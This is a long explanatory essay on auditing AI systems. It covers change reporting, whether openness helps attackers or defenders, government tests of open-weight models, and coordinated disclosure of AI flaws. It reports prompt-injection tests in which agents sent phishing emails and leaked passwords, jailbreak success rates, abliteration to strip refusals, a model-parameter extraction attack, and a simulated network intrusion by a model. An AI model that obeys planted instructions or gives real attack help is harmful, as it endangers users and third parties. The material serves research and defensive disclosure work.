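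The main objection to requiring providers to report changes and repeat evaluations is the burden on them. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object to the extra work, the greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. Nebius, a hosting company, told Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues that it changes its systems regularly. If every adjustment required a full evaluation lasting several weeks, providers would have to delay or abandon useful improvements. Constant reports could also make the few important changes hard to find among hundreds of trivial ones. Abraham and Bucknall reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for reporting changes and repeating evaluations, though they don't claim that the risks are the same.

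The cost objection applies much more strongly to repeated evaluations than to logging. A provider has to know which filter or system prompt it is using to run its service, so it could publish a dated entry for each change with little extra work. The capability trigger takes more work than it seems to, because the provider has to test the system after a change to find out whether it has crossed the threshold. A short set of tests could identify the changes that need a full evaluation. These tests would have to measure behaviour that matters for safety, since a method that can detect one step of fine-tuning would trigger full evaluations far too often.

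Providers might also tune their systems to pass a known set of tests while the systems' other behaviour changes. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving private tests to qualified outsiders, but accept that this would only reduce the problem. Their proposal also does not remove the terms of service that six of the nine developers use to restrict benchmarking.

Urgent repairs need different treatment. If someone discovers a way past a chatbot's safeguards, users are better off if the provider fixes the flaw that day instead of waiting for a new evaluation. The provider could log the repair immediately, withhold details that would help attackers, and test the changed system afterwards.

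## Does openness help those who repair flaws more than those who exploit them?

A provider may withhold the details of an urgent repair because attackers would read them too. Published code and weights raise the same problem on a larger scale, since people can search them for flaws to exploit as well as flaws to report. Cryptographers and programmers had argued about this for over a century before it came up with AI models.

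### Kerckhoffs's principle and "many eyes"

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs advised the designers of military ciphers to assume that the enemy knows how a cipher works. The cipher's security should depend entirely on the key, a short secret that users can easily change. An army whose key is stolen can then pick a new one without replacing the cipher. Cryptographers still follow this principle. It requires a design to remain secure after it is published, but it doesn't imply that publication makes the design safer.

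Eric Raymond, a programmer and advocate of open source software, argued in the 1990s that if enough people read a program's code, any given bug will be easy for at least one of them to spot. His opponents replied that attackers can read the code too.

### Anderson's symmetry argument

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under simple assumptions, publishing code helps attackers and defenders equally. His later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, explains the reasoning and its limits.

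Testers tend to find the most obvious flaws first, so each further flaw takes longer to find. After t hours of testing and repair, the chance of finding another flaw in the next hour is about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Ten times as much testing therefore makes a program about ten times as reliable.

Suppose that K is 1, that testers have spent 10,000 hours on a program, and that flaws take five times as long to find without the source code. Anderson cites an estimate of three to five times for mature software. If everyone has the code, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw that the testers missed. If nobody has it, the testers' 10,000 hours achieve only as much as 2,000 hours with the code would have, so they leave more flaws behind. An attacker with the code could then find one in about 2,000 hours, but without the code the attacker again needs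 about 10,000 hours.

| Who has the code | What the 10,000 hours of testing are worth | How long an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Nobody | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Only the testers | 10,000 hours | 50,000 hours |
| Only the attacker | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

Openness makes no difference if both sides have the same access. A company that tests with the code and keeps it secret gains a fivefold advantage. Anderson expected this advantage to be small in practice, because tens of thousands of outside users soon do far more testing without the code than a few dozen employees do with it. The worst case is when people test a program without its code and the code then leaks to an attacker.

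The argument assumes that a program has enough flaws for statistics to apply, that the flaws are independent, that people find them at random, and that the developer fixes each one as soon as someone finds it. Anderson did not think real systems met these conditions. He wanted people to stop arguing about openness in general and look at which conditions fail in a particular case.

### Where the symmetry breaks

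Repairs are often slow. According to a study Anderson cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. When he wrote, most attacks on networks used flaws that were already public and had patches available. In that situation, publishing a flaw mostly helps attackers, at least until people install the patch.

A large number of rare flaws also favours the attacker, who needs to find only one. Anderson gives the example of a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker would need about 1,000 hours to find one of them. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, but the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is only about 0.1%.

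Other departures from the model favour openness. Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and so, on the simple model, should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable. Anderson inferred that Linux had better code to begin with, or that its users tested it more effectively. A closed system can also seem secure simply because nobody has looked at it. Anderson described one such case, the processors that protect bank customers' PINs. Few people outside the payment industry had looked at them in about 20 years. Once researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

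An open system may also go unexamined. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in OpenSSL's public code for two years. OpenSSL is an open source library that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. A visitor could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and ask for it back. OpenSSL didn't check the length, so the server returned the message along with whatever was next to it in memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

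It's FOSS, a news site about open source software, argues that outside researchers caught the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL because they could audit the code. That fits how a Google engineer found it, by reading the code. But the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently while improving a tool that tests running servers and also works on closed software.

Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed for more than two years to xz, a compression program found in most versions of Linux, and became one of its maintainers. In 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let its creator run commands on other people's machines. Part of the backdoor was in the packaged release but not in the public repository, so even a careful reader of the repository would have missed some of it. An audit of an AI model can miss flaws in the same way if the model served to users differs from the one evaluated.

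Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in xz about five weeks after the first release that contained it, when he noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. Openness had not stopped Jia Tan from planting the backdoor, and no volunteer had spotted it by reading the code. But it let Freund trace the delay to its cause himself, and let others confirm what he found. If xz had been closed source, he could have reported the slow logins to the vendor and waited for it to investigate.

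### AI systems that search for flaws

Raymond's claim depended on people being willing to read the code, but mostly they weren't. By 2026, AI systems were good enough at finding vulnerabilities to do much of that reading for anyone who pointed them at a public repository.

Some organisations responded by closing their code, including the scheduling company Cal.com, which did so in April 2026 after five years as an open source business. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Bailey Pumfleet compares publishing code to handing attackers the blueprints to a vault. Pumfleet argues that skilled hackers used to need a lot of time to find and exploit a flaw, whereas AI can methodically scan an entire codebase. One example is a 27-year-old flaw in a BSD operating system known for its attention to security, which AI had recently found and turned into working attacks within hours. Cal.com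 had tried several AI security products, but each reported different vulnerabilities, so the company could not tell when its code was safe.

NHS England followed, telling its staff to make all source code repositories private by default from 11 May unless its engineering board approved an exception, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* (Willison, 2026) connects the decision to vulnerabilities the NHS had learned of through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software with its Mythos model. In *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026), Terence Eden published a leaked message, attributed to a senior technical person at NHS England, that gave Mythos as the reason and suggested the closure would last until the organisation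 was "on top of that risk". Eden, who had spent years promoting open source inside the British government, was dismayed by the decision.

Three days after the NHS rule took effect, Britain's Government Digital Service advised the opposite. Its *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* tells departments to keep code open by default. It concedes that published code modestly reduces an attacker's uncertainty and speeds up analysis, and that AI may increase this effect. But it says the danger comes mainly from the flaws themselves and from slow repairs, and that attackers can find flaws without the source code by probing a running service or analysing the compiled program. Departments may still close code if they can describe a specific attacker, what that attacker would gain from publication and a realistic route to harm. They should not use secrecy to make up for a lack of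 staff to maintain a system.

The two sides disagree partly about the factor of five in the example above. If AI can read a million lines of code overnight but probes a live website slowly, having the code becomes more valuable. If AI gets equally good at both, the factor shrinks towards one and closing the code achieves little. Neither Pumfleet nor the Government Digital Service offers a measurement. The factor probably also depends on the software. Attackers can study the compiled version of a program installed on their own computers, but with a web service like Cal.com's they have only the interface.

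AI also weakens Anderson's reason for discounting the advantage a company gets from testing with code that outsiders can't see. He assumed that paid testers were few and expensive, but a company can now have AI systems search its private code for thousands of hours, so outsiders may no longer do most of the testing. This makes Cal.com's decision more defensible than it would have been in 2002, provided that the company searches its own code. If it closes the code and then becomes less vigilant, it has the false sense of security that the Government Digital Service warns about.

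There is a better case for closing code temporarily. Anderson's symmetry holds only in the long run. When a new kind of attack appears, people can quickly check whether it works on published code, while defenders need time to catch up. But closing code doesn't remove existing copies, and the Government Digital Service points out that researchers or attackers may already have copied even obscure repositories. Cal.com had substantially rewritten parts of its production code, such as the system that checks users' identities, so the old public version would be less helpful to an attacker. Closing an NHS program that hasn't changed since last year protects it much less. It also stops other public bodies from reusing or checking new versions, and reopening code becomes harder as the private and public versions diverge.

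The speed of repairs matters whichever policy an organisation chooses. Avery Pennarun of the software company Tailscale discussed this on stage with Cal.com's chief executive (blogging as apenwarr, 2026, *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*). AI now finds bugs and writes fixes faster than people can review them, so Pennarun expects review to become the bottleneck and wants to use AI for review too. If review does not speed up, a project's maintainers could know about hundreds of flaws while most remain open to attack.

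### What outsiders have found in open AI systems

On 31 March 2023, Twitter published much of the code that ranks posts in its users' feeds. Within a week, one mechanism in that code had an official vulnerability number. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-29218*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, a group of accounts could lower a user's reputation score by coordinating to unfollow, mute, block and report that user. Dark Reading's *Twitter 'Shadow Ban' Bug Gets Official CVE* (2023) explains that someone with enough automated accounts could use this mechanism to suppress a user's posts in other people's feeds.

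Twitter disputed the entry, saying it had deliberately let such signals affect ranking. Both sides have a point, because a rule that demotes widely blocked accounts will catch spammers but will also let organised groups demote an account by blocking it together. Publishing the code let outsiders argue about the actual rule. It may not have taught attackers much, since the entry records attacks in March as well as April and the code appeared only on the last day of March.

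Open weights allow outsiders to test a model without asking permission. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has done this with several Chinese models. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud servers. DeepSeek's published results suggested the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) estimated the gap at about eight months. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

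CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. CAISI also ran the model itself, so DeepSeek never saw the secret questions. To make sure that the poor results weren't due to a faulty setup, CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test.

NIST's CAISI has also used downloaded weights to test safeguards. In September 2025, its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also built agents, which carry out tasks using email and other programs, and planted instructions to divert them from the user's task. Agents using the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow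 these instructions as agents using leading American models. In a simulated office, they sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* confirms that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using DeepSeek's interface.

The next year's results were more mixed. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded what was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, with or without a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it, without malicious wording, to turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

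These comparisons aren't entirely even. In its safeguard tests for GLM-5.2, CAISI used the American companies' public products with their filters on, while GLM-5.2 had only the safeguards in its weights. CAISI warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results. The tests do show what a company gets if it downloads the model and adds nothing, which is how many people use open weights.

In another evaluation, CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking about politically sensitive subjects in four languages. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. A buyer who tested the model only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

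Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, shows the limits of testing without the weights. The British and American institutes examined it in July 2026, in the days before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that they could run only some of their tests because of the way the model was hosted. But testers who wait for the weights to be published can no longer affect the decision to release them.

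In August 2025, OpenAI offered outsiders $500,000 in prizes for finding previously unreported flaws in gpt-oss-20b, one of its open-weight models. Contestants could submit up to five flaws each, along with the material needed to reproduce them. Everyone had the same weights, so the judges could run an entry on the model the contestant had used, knowing it had not changed.

### Why weights differ from code

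With ordinary software, the people who run a program usually want its flaws fixed. With an AI model, this depends on the flaw. A company whose agent obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's email wants a better version, and openness helps it much as Raymond said. If the flaw is that the model will help write malware, the person exploiting it runs the model and has no reason to install a repair. The victims can't repair it either, because they don't control that copy. Anderson's symmetry is therefore a poor guide to dangerous abilities, since he assumed that defenders fix each flaw as soon as they find it.

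Kerckhoffs's principle does not help much here either. It applies when the enemy knows the design of a system but defenders still control it, whereas a criminal with the weights can change the system itself. The earlier experiments showed how easily fine-tuning removes a model's refusals. Abliteration, another common method, does not require any harmful training examples. It compares a model's activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers, then edits the weights to suppress the difference.

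CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, describes a pilot benchmark in which Tech Against Terrorism tested how willing closed and open-weight models were to help terrorists and how much practical help they gave. The results were generally poor, and the abliterated open-weight models had almost no guardrails. CAISI treats its results on GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse, because it only tried prompts.

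Closed models' safeguards fail too, but the provider can close an offender's account, watch for similar requests and change the filter for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model loses these options once people have downloaded the files, which can't be recalled. A copied model also doesn't become obsolete the way copied website code does when the site changes. Weaknesses found in open models can also carry over to closed ones.

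How serious this is depends on what the model can do. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps are harder, so reaching step 17 takes less than half the total work.

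However, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards never interfered. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. Four closed models had completed the same exercise before, but their providers still filtered and monitored their use.

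### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer can't add safeguards to copies of a model that people already have, so it may try to keep a dangerous ability out of the weights before release. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 and released as open weights in early November. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the reinforcement learning exercises, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A similar version without these measures scored 90.5%.

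The reduction is real but not large, and the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor. Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills, which probably account for much of its remaining hacking ability, because someone who understands a program well enough to repair it already knows much of what they need to break it.

Filtering is harder to undo than refusal training because fine-tuning can restore an ability that a model has learned and been trained not to use, but there is less to restore if the model never saw the material. An attacker would have to teach it, which takes data and expertise. Moonshot's two scores don't show how much of either an attacker would need. Anyone with enough computing power can now investigate this by retraining the filtered model on attack material and measuring how quickly its score recovers.

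Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is relative, so it permits more dangerous open models as closed ones improve. It could still be sensible if defenders use the stronger closed models to find and repair flaws first. Their head start would be the time it takes open models to catch up with closed ones. A head start of four months wouldn't protect a hospital that takes a year to install a patch.

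### Who wants what

Moonshot argues that open weights improve security because more organisations can use them to inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody else pays attention to. A hospital might also prefer to run an open-weight model on its own machines so that it doesn't have to send its code to an outside company.

The Chinese government has supported open releases but is becoming more cautious. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that in a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to seize a historic opportunity to encourage open source and also warned about AI's advance. The article suggests that limits may now be necessary. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. It is unclear how such rules would apply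 to a general-purpose model that anyone can download.

In the United States, the leading critics of Chinese open-weight models do not oppose open weights as such. In a joint report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen of House committees warn that these models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. They compare the models to the cheap Huawei equipment that American carriers bought and later had to remove at public expense. One of their main recommendations is to build an American alternative, because they found that the country has no competitive open-weight model at the price and performance customers want.

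The comparison with Huawei is imperfect, because a company can run a downloaded model without any connection to its developer. But the chairmen also say that the models' behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. That worry is reasonable, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some planted flaws can't feasibly be found even with the weights. It applies equally to an American model whose developer one has no reason to trust.

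Much of the disagreement over releasing weights is about measurable facts. One is how long the head start lasts. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind the American frontier in general and about four months in hacking, and Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind in December. Another is how much an open-weight model adds to what criminals can already do with closed models and a jailbreak. The tests above measure abilities in simulations, so counting real attacks that relied on open weights would be better evidence. Moonshot's claim about old software could also be tested by counting the flaws that organisations find and repair with open models.

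Better measurements won't settle who should bear the risk. The benefits of a release go to its many users, while the harm may fall on people who never chose to use the model. Governments also care which country supplies the world's models, and that has little to do with how many flaws get fixed. A developer can publish a model's weights later but can't take them back once they are out, which favours waiting when the danger is unclear. But while the developer waits, outsiders can examine the model only on the developer's terms.

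## How is a flaw reported, and who can fix it?

An outsider who finds a flaw in an AI system usually can't repair it, so the discovery is of little use until it reaches someone who can. Security researchers handle this through coordinated disclosure. The finder confirms the flaw, records it, works out who needs to know and agrees on a deadline with them. The recipients then fix the flaw, and the finder publishes the details.

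This routine developed around ordinary software, where a flaw normally appears in every test, affects one program and disappears once a programmer corrects the code. A flaw in an AI system may appear only occasionally, may also affect other companies' models, and may require retraining to fix.

### Confirming the flaw

The shop's chatbot reveals other customers' addresses in response to a certain phrase. A tester who has seen this once can't tell whether it was a fluke, because a chatbot's answers vary between conversations. To find out without exposing a real customer, the tester opens two accounts with invented addresses and uses the first to ask for the address on the second. In 200 new conversations, the chatbot reveals it 14 times, or 7%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 4% to 11%.

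The tester should choose the wording before counting leaks. Someone who tries fifty phrases and reports only the one that happened to cause leaks most often will overstate the problem, just as a developer overstates a model's quality by publishing only the best of many leaderboard scores.

The recipient can also use the failure rate to decide how many times to test. If the shop's engineers try the phrase ten times, they have a 48% chance (0.93^10) of seeing no leak. They need 42 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Without the rate, they might give up after ten and dismiss a real flaw as impossible to reproduce.

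Every language model makes some mistakes, so it is harder to say when an occasional failure counts as a flaw. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a public event where a panel had to decide this. At DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, 495 people spent two days in August 2024 looking for flaws in OLMo, Ai2's fully open model, which ran with a filter called WildGuard. They submitted 200 reports. The panel, which included Ai2's own staff, judged whether each problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. The organisers had made the documentation's claims unrealistically ambitious so that participants could find many failures that contradicted them.

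The judges sent most submissions back at the first check, most often because the participant had shown only one example of a kind of failure the judges already knew about. The judges wanted evidence that the system failed systematically. To keep participants interested, they began paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a systematic failure. They stopped paying for single jailbreaks at the end of the first day because participants could produce them in bulk.

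One security engineer found both decisions frustrating but kept talking to the judges, learned to build a systematic case, and earned $2,350 of the $7,400 they paid out. This suggests many testers could write better reports if someone explained what the recipient needs. But the engineer needed a lot of conversation in person, which a company that takes reports by email is unlikely to offer.

The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could submit only the failures undetected. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. A company that receives a report from a stranger has no such record unless its own logs cover the tests. The tester should therefore send all 200 transcripts, including the 186 in which nothing went wrong.

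### Writing the report

Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, propose a standard form for AI flaws. It asks for the system, the time of the test, the steps that reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. If the flaw is in a model's outputs, they also recommend stating how often the bad output appears. A report on the shop's chatbot might look like this:

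| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The shop's customer service chatbot, which runs on another company's language model |
| Snapshot | "model-x-2026-09-14", according to the shop's help page |
| Access route | The shop's public website, from an ordinary customer account in Britain |
| Time of test | 2 November 2026, 09:00 to 13:00 GMT |
| Steps | Open two accounts with invented addresses and place an order from each. Start a new conversation from the first account. Send the attached phrase with the second account's order number. |
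| Result | The chatbot should refuse, but sometimes gives the second account's address |
| Policy violated | The shop's privacy notice, which promises to show an address only to the account holder |
| Failure rate | 14 of 200 new conversations (7%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 11%) |
| Evidence | Transcripts of all 200 conversations |
| Publication | Nothing public yet; the tester proposes to publish after 90 days |

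Longpre and colleagues designed a common reporting form in their FLARE-AI project. Developers told them that repairing a flaw requires knowing the model, the version, the access route and the user's location. Claude, for example, has several versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. On most existing forms, testers enter only the model's name or put the other details in a free-text box. Testers can't always report the exact version (the snapshot), since most chatbots don't display it. The best substitute is the exact time of the interaction, because the provider should be able to look up which snapshot it was serving then.

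The policy field takes more thought than it would for ordinary software. A program that crashes has a flaw whatever its purpose, but a chatbot's answer may be fine in one product and a serious failure in another. McGregor and colleagues note that nobody can show that a system violates its intended use unless the developer has stated that use.

A policy researcher at DEF CON noticed that OLMo's model card could be taken to mean that the model was suitable for legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and that some of it was wrong or invented. Lawyers using other chatbots had already filed court documents that cited non-existent cases. The judges accepted the report and changed the model card to rule out legal advice.

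This repair changed only the documentation. McGregor and colleagues think it makes the same harm much less likely among responsible users, but they didn't measure this, and OLMo could still answer anyone who hadn't read the card. They also point out that ruling out uses one at a time means waiting for someone to discover each danger. A developer could instead list the uses it supports and treat all others as unsupported, though that conflicts with selling a model as good for everything.

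The last field matters because a company may have months to fix a secret flaw but only hours to fix one that is already on social media. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they rely on this information to set priorities. Only two of the 12 reporting systems the researchers compared asked for it, Google's and the one run by CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities.

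Some evidence should not go into a report. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, a tester may commit a crime by keeping or sending the output, even to the developer. Only one of the 12 systems had guidance on this for people reporting flaws.

### Finding the recipients

Several organisations may have contributed to the chatbot's flaw. The shop wrote the system prompt and connected the chatbot to its order records, another company developed the model, and a third may host it. Other shops that use the model may have the same leak without knowing it. Flaws often transfer between models from different developers, as Longpre and Appel note, so an attack that works on one may work on several.

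Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports of flaws with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same vulnerability. A tester therefore has to contact each developer separately, and many testers don't know how. Even AI researchers who look for flaws were often unaware that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

The 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared belong to developers, security bodies and public databases of AI incidents. Their forms ranged from 7 fields, in OpenAI's on the bug bounty site Bugcrowd, to 53, in that of the US non-profit MITRE. A long form lets the recipient act sooner but puts people off reporting. Three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, nine allowed for public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms also classify flaws and harms in incompatible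 ways, so a tester can't simply copy answers between them. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

The FLARE-AI tool lets a tester fill in one form for many recipients. The tester first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the tool directs the tester to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. Otherwise it shows only the questions that apply. Six fields are compulsory and up to 30 are available. The tool then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the system and the flaw. The tester chooses which of them should get it.

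When FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produced a list of recipients and a report to download, so testers still didn't have to write a separate report for each recipient. Its designers consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but have yet to measure whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also acknowledge that gathering reports of unrepaired flaws in one place would attract attackers. The tool reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally.

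A common report form can't help if a company has no channel for receiving it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, searched for the reporting policies of 264 companies that the market research firm Gartner lists as AI vendors. They found no public reporting channel at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. The share without a channel was 8% among companies that develop models and 68% among vendors of data science and machine learning platforms. A tester who finds a flaw in a well-known chatbot can therefore usually report it somewhere, but may have no way to report the same flaw in a smaller company's product.

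A channel may also exclude the kind of flaw the tester has found. Piao and colleagues counted how vendors treated various problems in the policies that mentioned them:

| Type of problem | Vendors that accept reports | Vendors that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Extraction of a model's secret internals | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in what a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
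| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (statements the model makes up) | 1 | 6 |

Most vendors would therefore accept a report about the shop's chatbot, because the chatbot gives away other people's data. If a jailbreak got the same chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, many would reject the report. Google's stated reasons are that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. Meta excludes problems that nobody can reproduce consistently, and OpenAI excludes those it can't fix directly.

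These reasons make sense for a programme that pays people for each bug, as the rush for $50 prizes at DEF CON showed. But a jailbreak can harm people outside the session if the user acts on the answer, and a failure that appears 7% of the time is real even though a single attempt will usually miss it. A vendor that doesn't pay for jailbreaks may also still accept reports of them. Eight vendors offer another channel for AI problems they don't pay for, and one bounty programme is devoted to universal jailbreaks.

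The exclusions matter because most of the real incidents Piao and colleagues examined involved unsafe content, while the policies focused on technical vulnerabilities. Their figures only go up to August 2025, and current policies may be broader because vendors were revising them quickly. At least twenty vendors made AI-related changes in 2024.

### Agreeing a deadline and publishing

A deadline puts pressure on the company to repair the flaw and lets users know when they will learn of it. Of the vendors whose policies mention AI, 65% say how soon they will respond to a report, compared with 31% of the others. Some vendors name a period, such as 90 days, and others promise only to reply as soon as possible.

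One deadline may not suit everyone who has to act. The shop might be able to block the leak in a day, while the model's developer needs two months to retrain and another developer whose model has the same flaw never replies. If the tester publishes the phrase as soon as the shop is safe, every other business that uses the model becomes easy to attack. Waiting for the last company may leave customers unaware for months that their addresses are exposed. The tester could first publish a warning, with advice on how to limit what the chatbot can look up, and hold back the phrase.

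Longpre and Appel would give such decisions to a new AI Disclosure Coordination Center. It would pass each report to the affected companies, set the period before publication, and consider requests to extend it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the longer paper behind their proposal, recommends this particularly for flaws that many developers share. CERT and similar bodies already coordinate disclosure for software and have begun to accept AI vulnerabilities, so extending their work may be easier than starting a new organisation. Either way, the coordinating body would need people who can judge problems in law, medicine or chemistry as well as computing. The DEF CON judges sometimes had to ask a legal expert, or work out whether a chemical formula described something dangerous.

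The procedure can work well for AI without a central body. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that customers could work out some of the hidden parameters of several commercial language models by sending carefully chosen queries. For under $20, the team recovered one complete layer from each of two OpenAI models. This was a small part of each model, but providers had assumed that their interfaces did not reveal any parameters.

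Carlini and colleagues reported the attack to every service they knew was vulnerable, and to several other popular services in case a variant worked on them. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting the layers, checked the result with the company, and then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder, and the researchers published the method with suggested defenses.

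The conditions were unusually favourable. Most of the researchers worked for Google DeepMind and one worked for OpenAI, so they were not outsiders. The flaw also threatened the providers' own property, and providers are keenest to hear about that kind of problem. An independent tester with evidence of harmful medical advice might wait much longer for a reply, and might also fear legal action for testing the system at all.

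The repair may have made auditing harder. The attack relied on detailed output probabilities and on a setting that let customers alter them, both of which are useful for grey-box testing. A provider that removes such features from its public interface protects the model from theft but also takes a tool away from honest testers. It could restore the features for approved auditors, but they would then need its permission.

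### Who can repair what

The shop can make the most reliable repair by changing the chatbot's connection to the shop's records so that the chatbot can retrieve only the logged-in customer's orders. The phrase then can't reveal anyone else's address, whatever the model writes. The model's developer could instead train the model to resist the phrase. This would help every business that uses the model, but it would probably make the leak rarer rather than impossible.

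Testers can easily misjudge which part needs repair. While processing reports, the DEF CON judges discovered that the organisers had connected the WildGuard filter to the OLMo model more permissively than the judges expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the software sent the request to OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. OLMo might not follow those instructions, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants couldn't see this setting, even though the model and the filter were both public, so they were partly testing a choice the organisers had made for the event.

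A repair can also cause new problems. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, recommend that organisations track each finding, rank it by risk, repair it and check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. If the shop added a filter that blocked every address, customers could no longer check where their own parcels were going. Retraining can have wider effects because it changes numbers that the model also uses for unrelated tasks.

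The provider of a closed model can repair it for everyone at once, without waiting for customers to install anything. But outsiders can't inspect the change. They can only repeat the test, and a partial improvement is hard to confirm. Suppose the tester runs another 200 conversations after the repair and the chatbot leaks the address in 7 of them. Even if the provider had changed nothing, chance alone would produce a difference this large more than one time in ten, although the rate seems to have halved. If the chatbot never leaks the address in the 200 conversations, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1.5%.

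A perfect score on a retest might mean only that the provider has blocked the exact wording that was reported. The tester should therefore try new wordings, ideally including some held back from the original report. Even the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't confirm OpenAI's repair of GPT-5.5, so an ordinary tester is unlikely to do better. A dated public note naming the repaired version would at least let the tester know when to run the test again.

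Anyone with the skill and computing power can fix a flaw in an open-weight model by fine-tuning the weights. They can then publish the result so that others can run the old and new versions side by side. With a fully open model, they may also be able to trace the flaw to particular training data. Anyone can see every change the judges made to OLMo's model card during the event.

The difficulty is getting people to use the repaired version, because the developer can't replace their copies and many have been modified. A hospital that has fine-tuned the flawed weights on its own records, for example, must fine-tune and test the corrected model, or find a way to apply the correction to its own version. Companies that have built products on the hospital's version, or on a compressed copy of it, must then do the same. The developer may not know that any of these users exist, so publishing the flaw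 may be the only way to warn them, but it also informs people who want to exploit the old copies.

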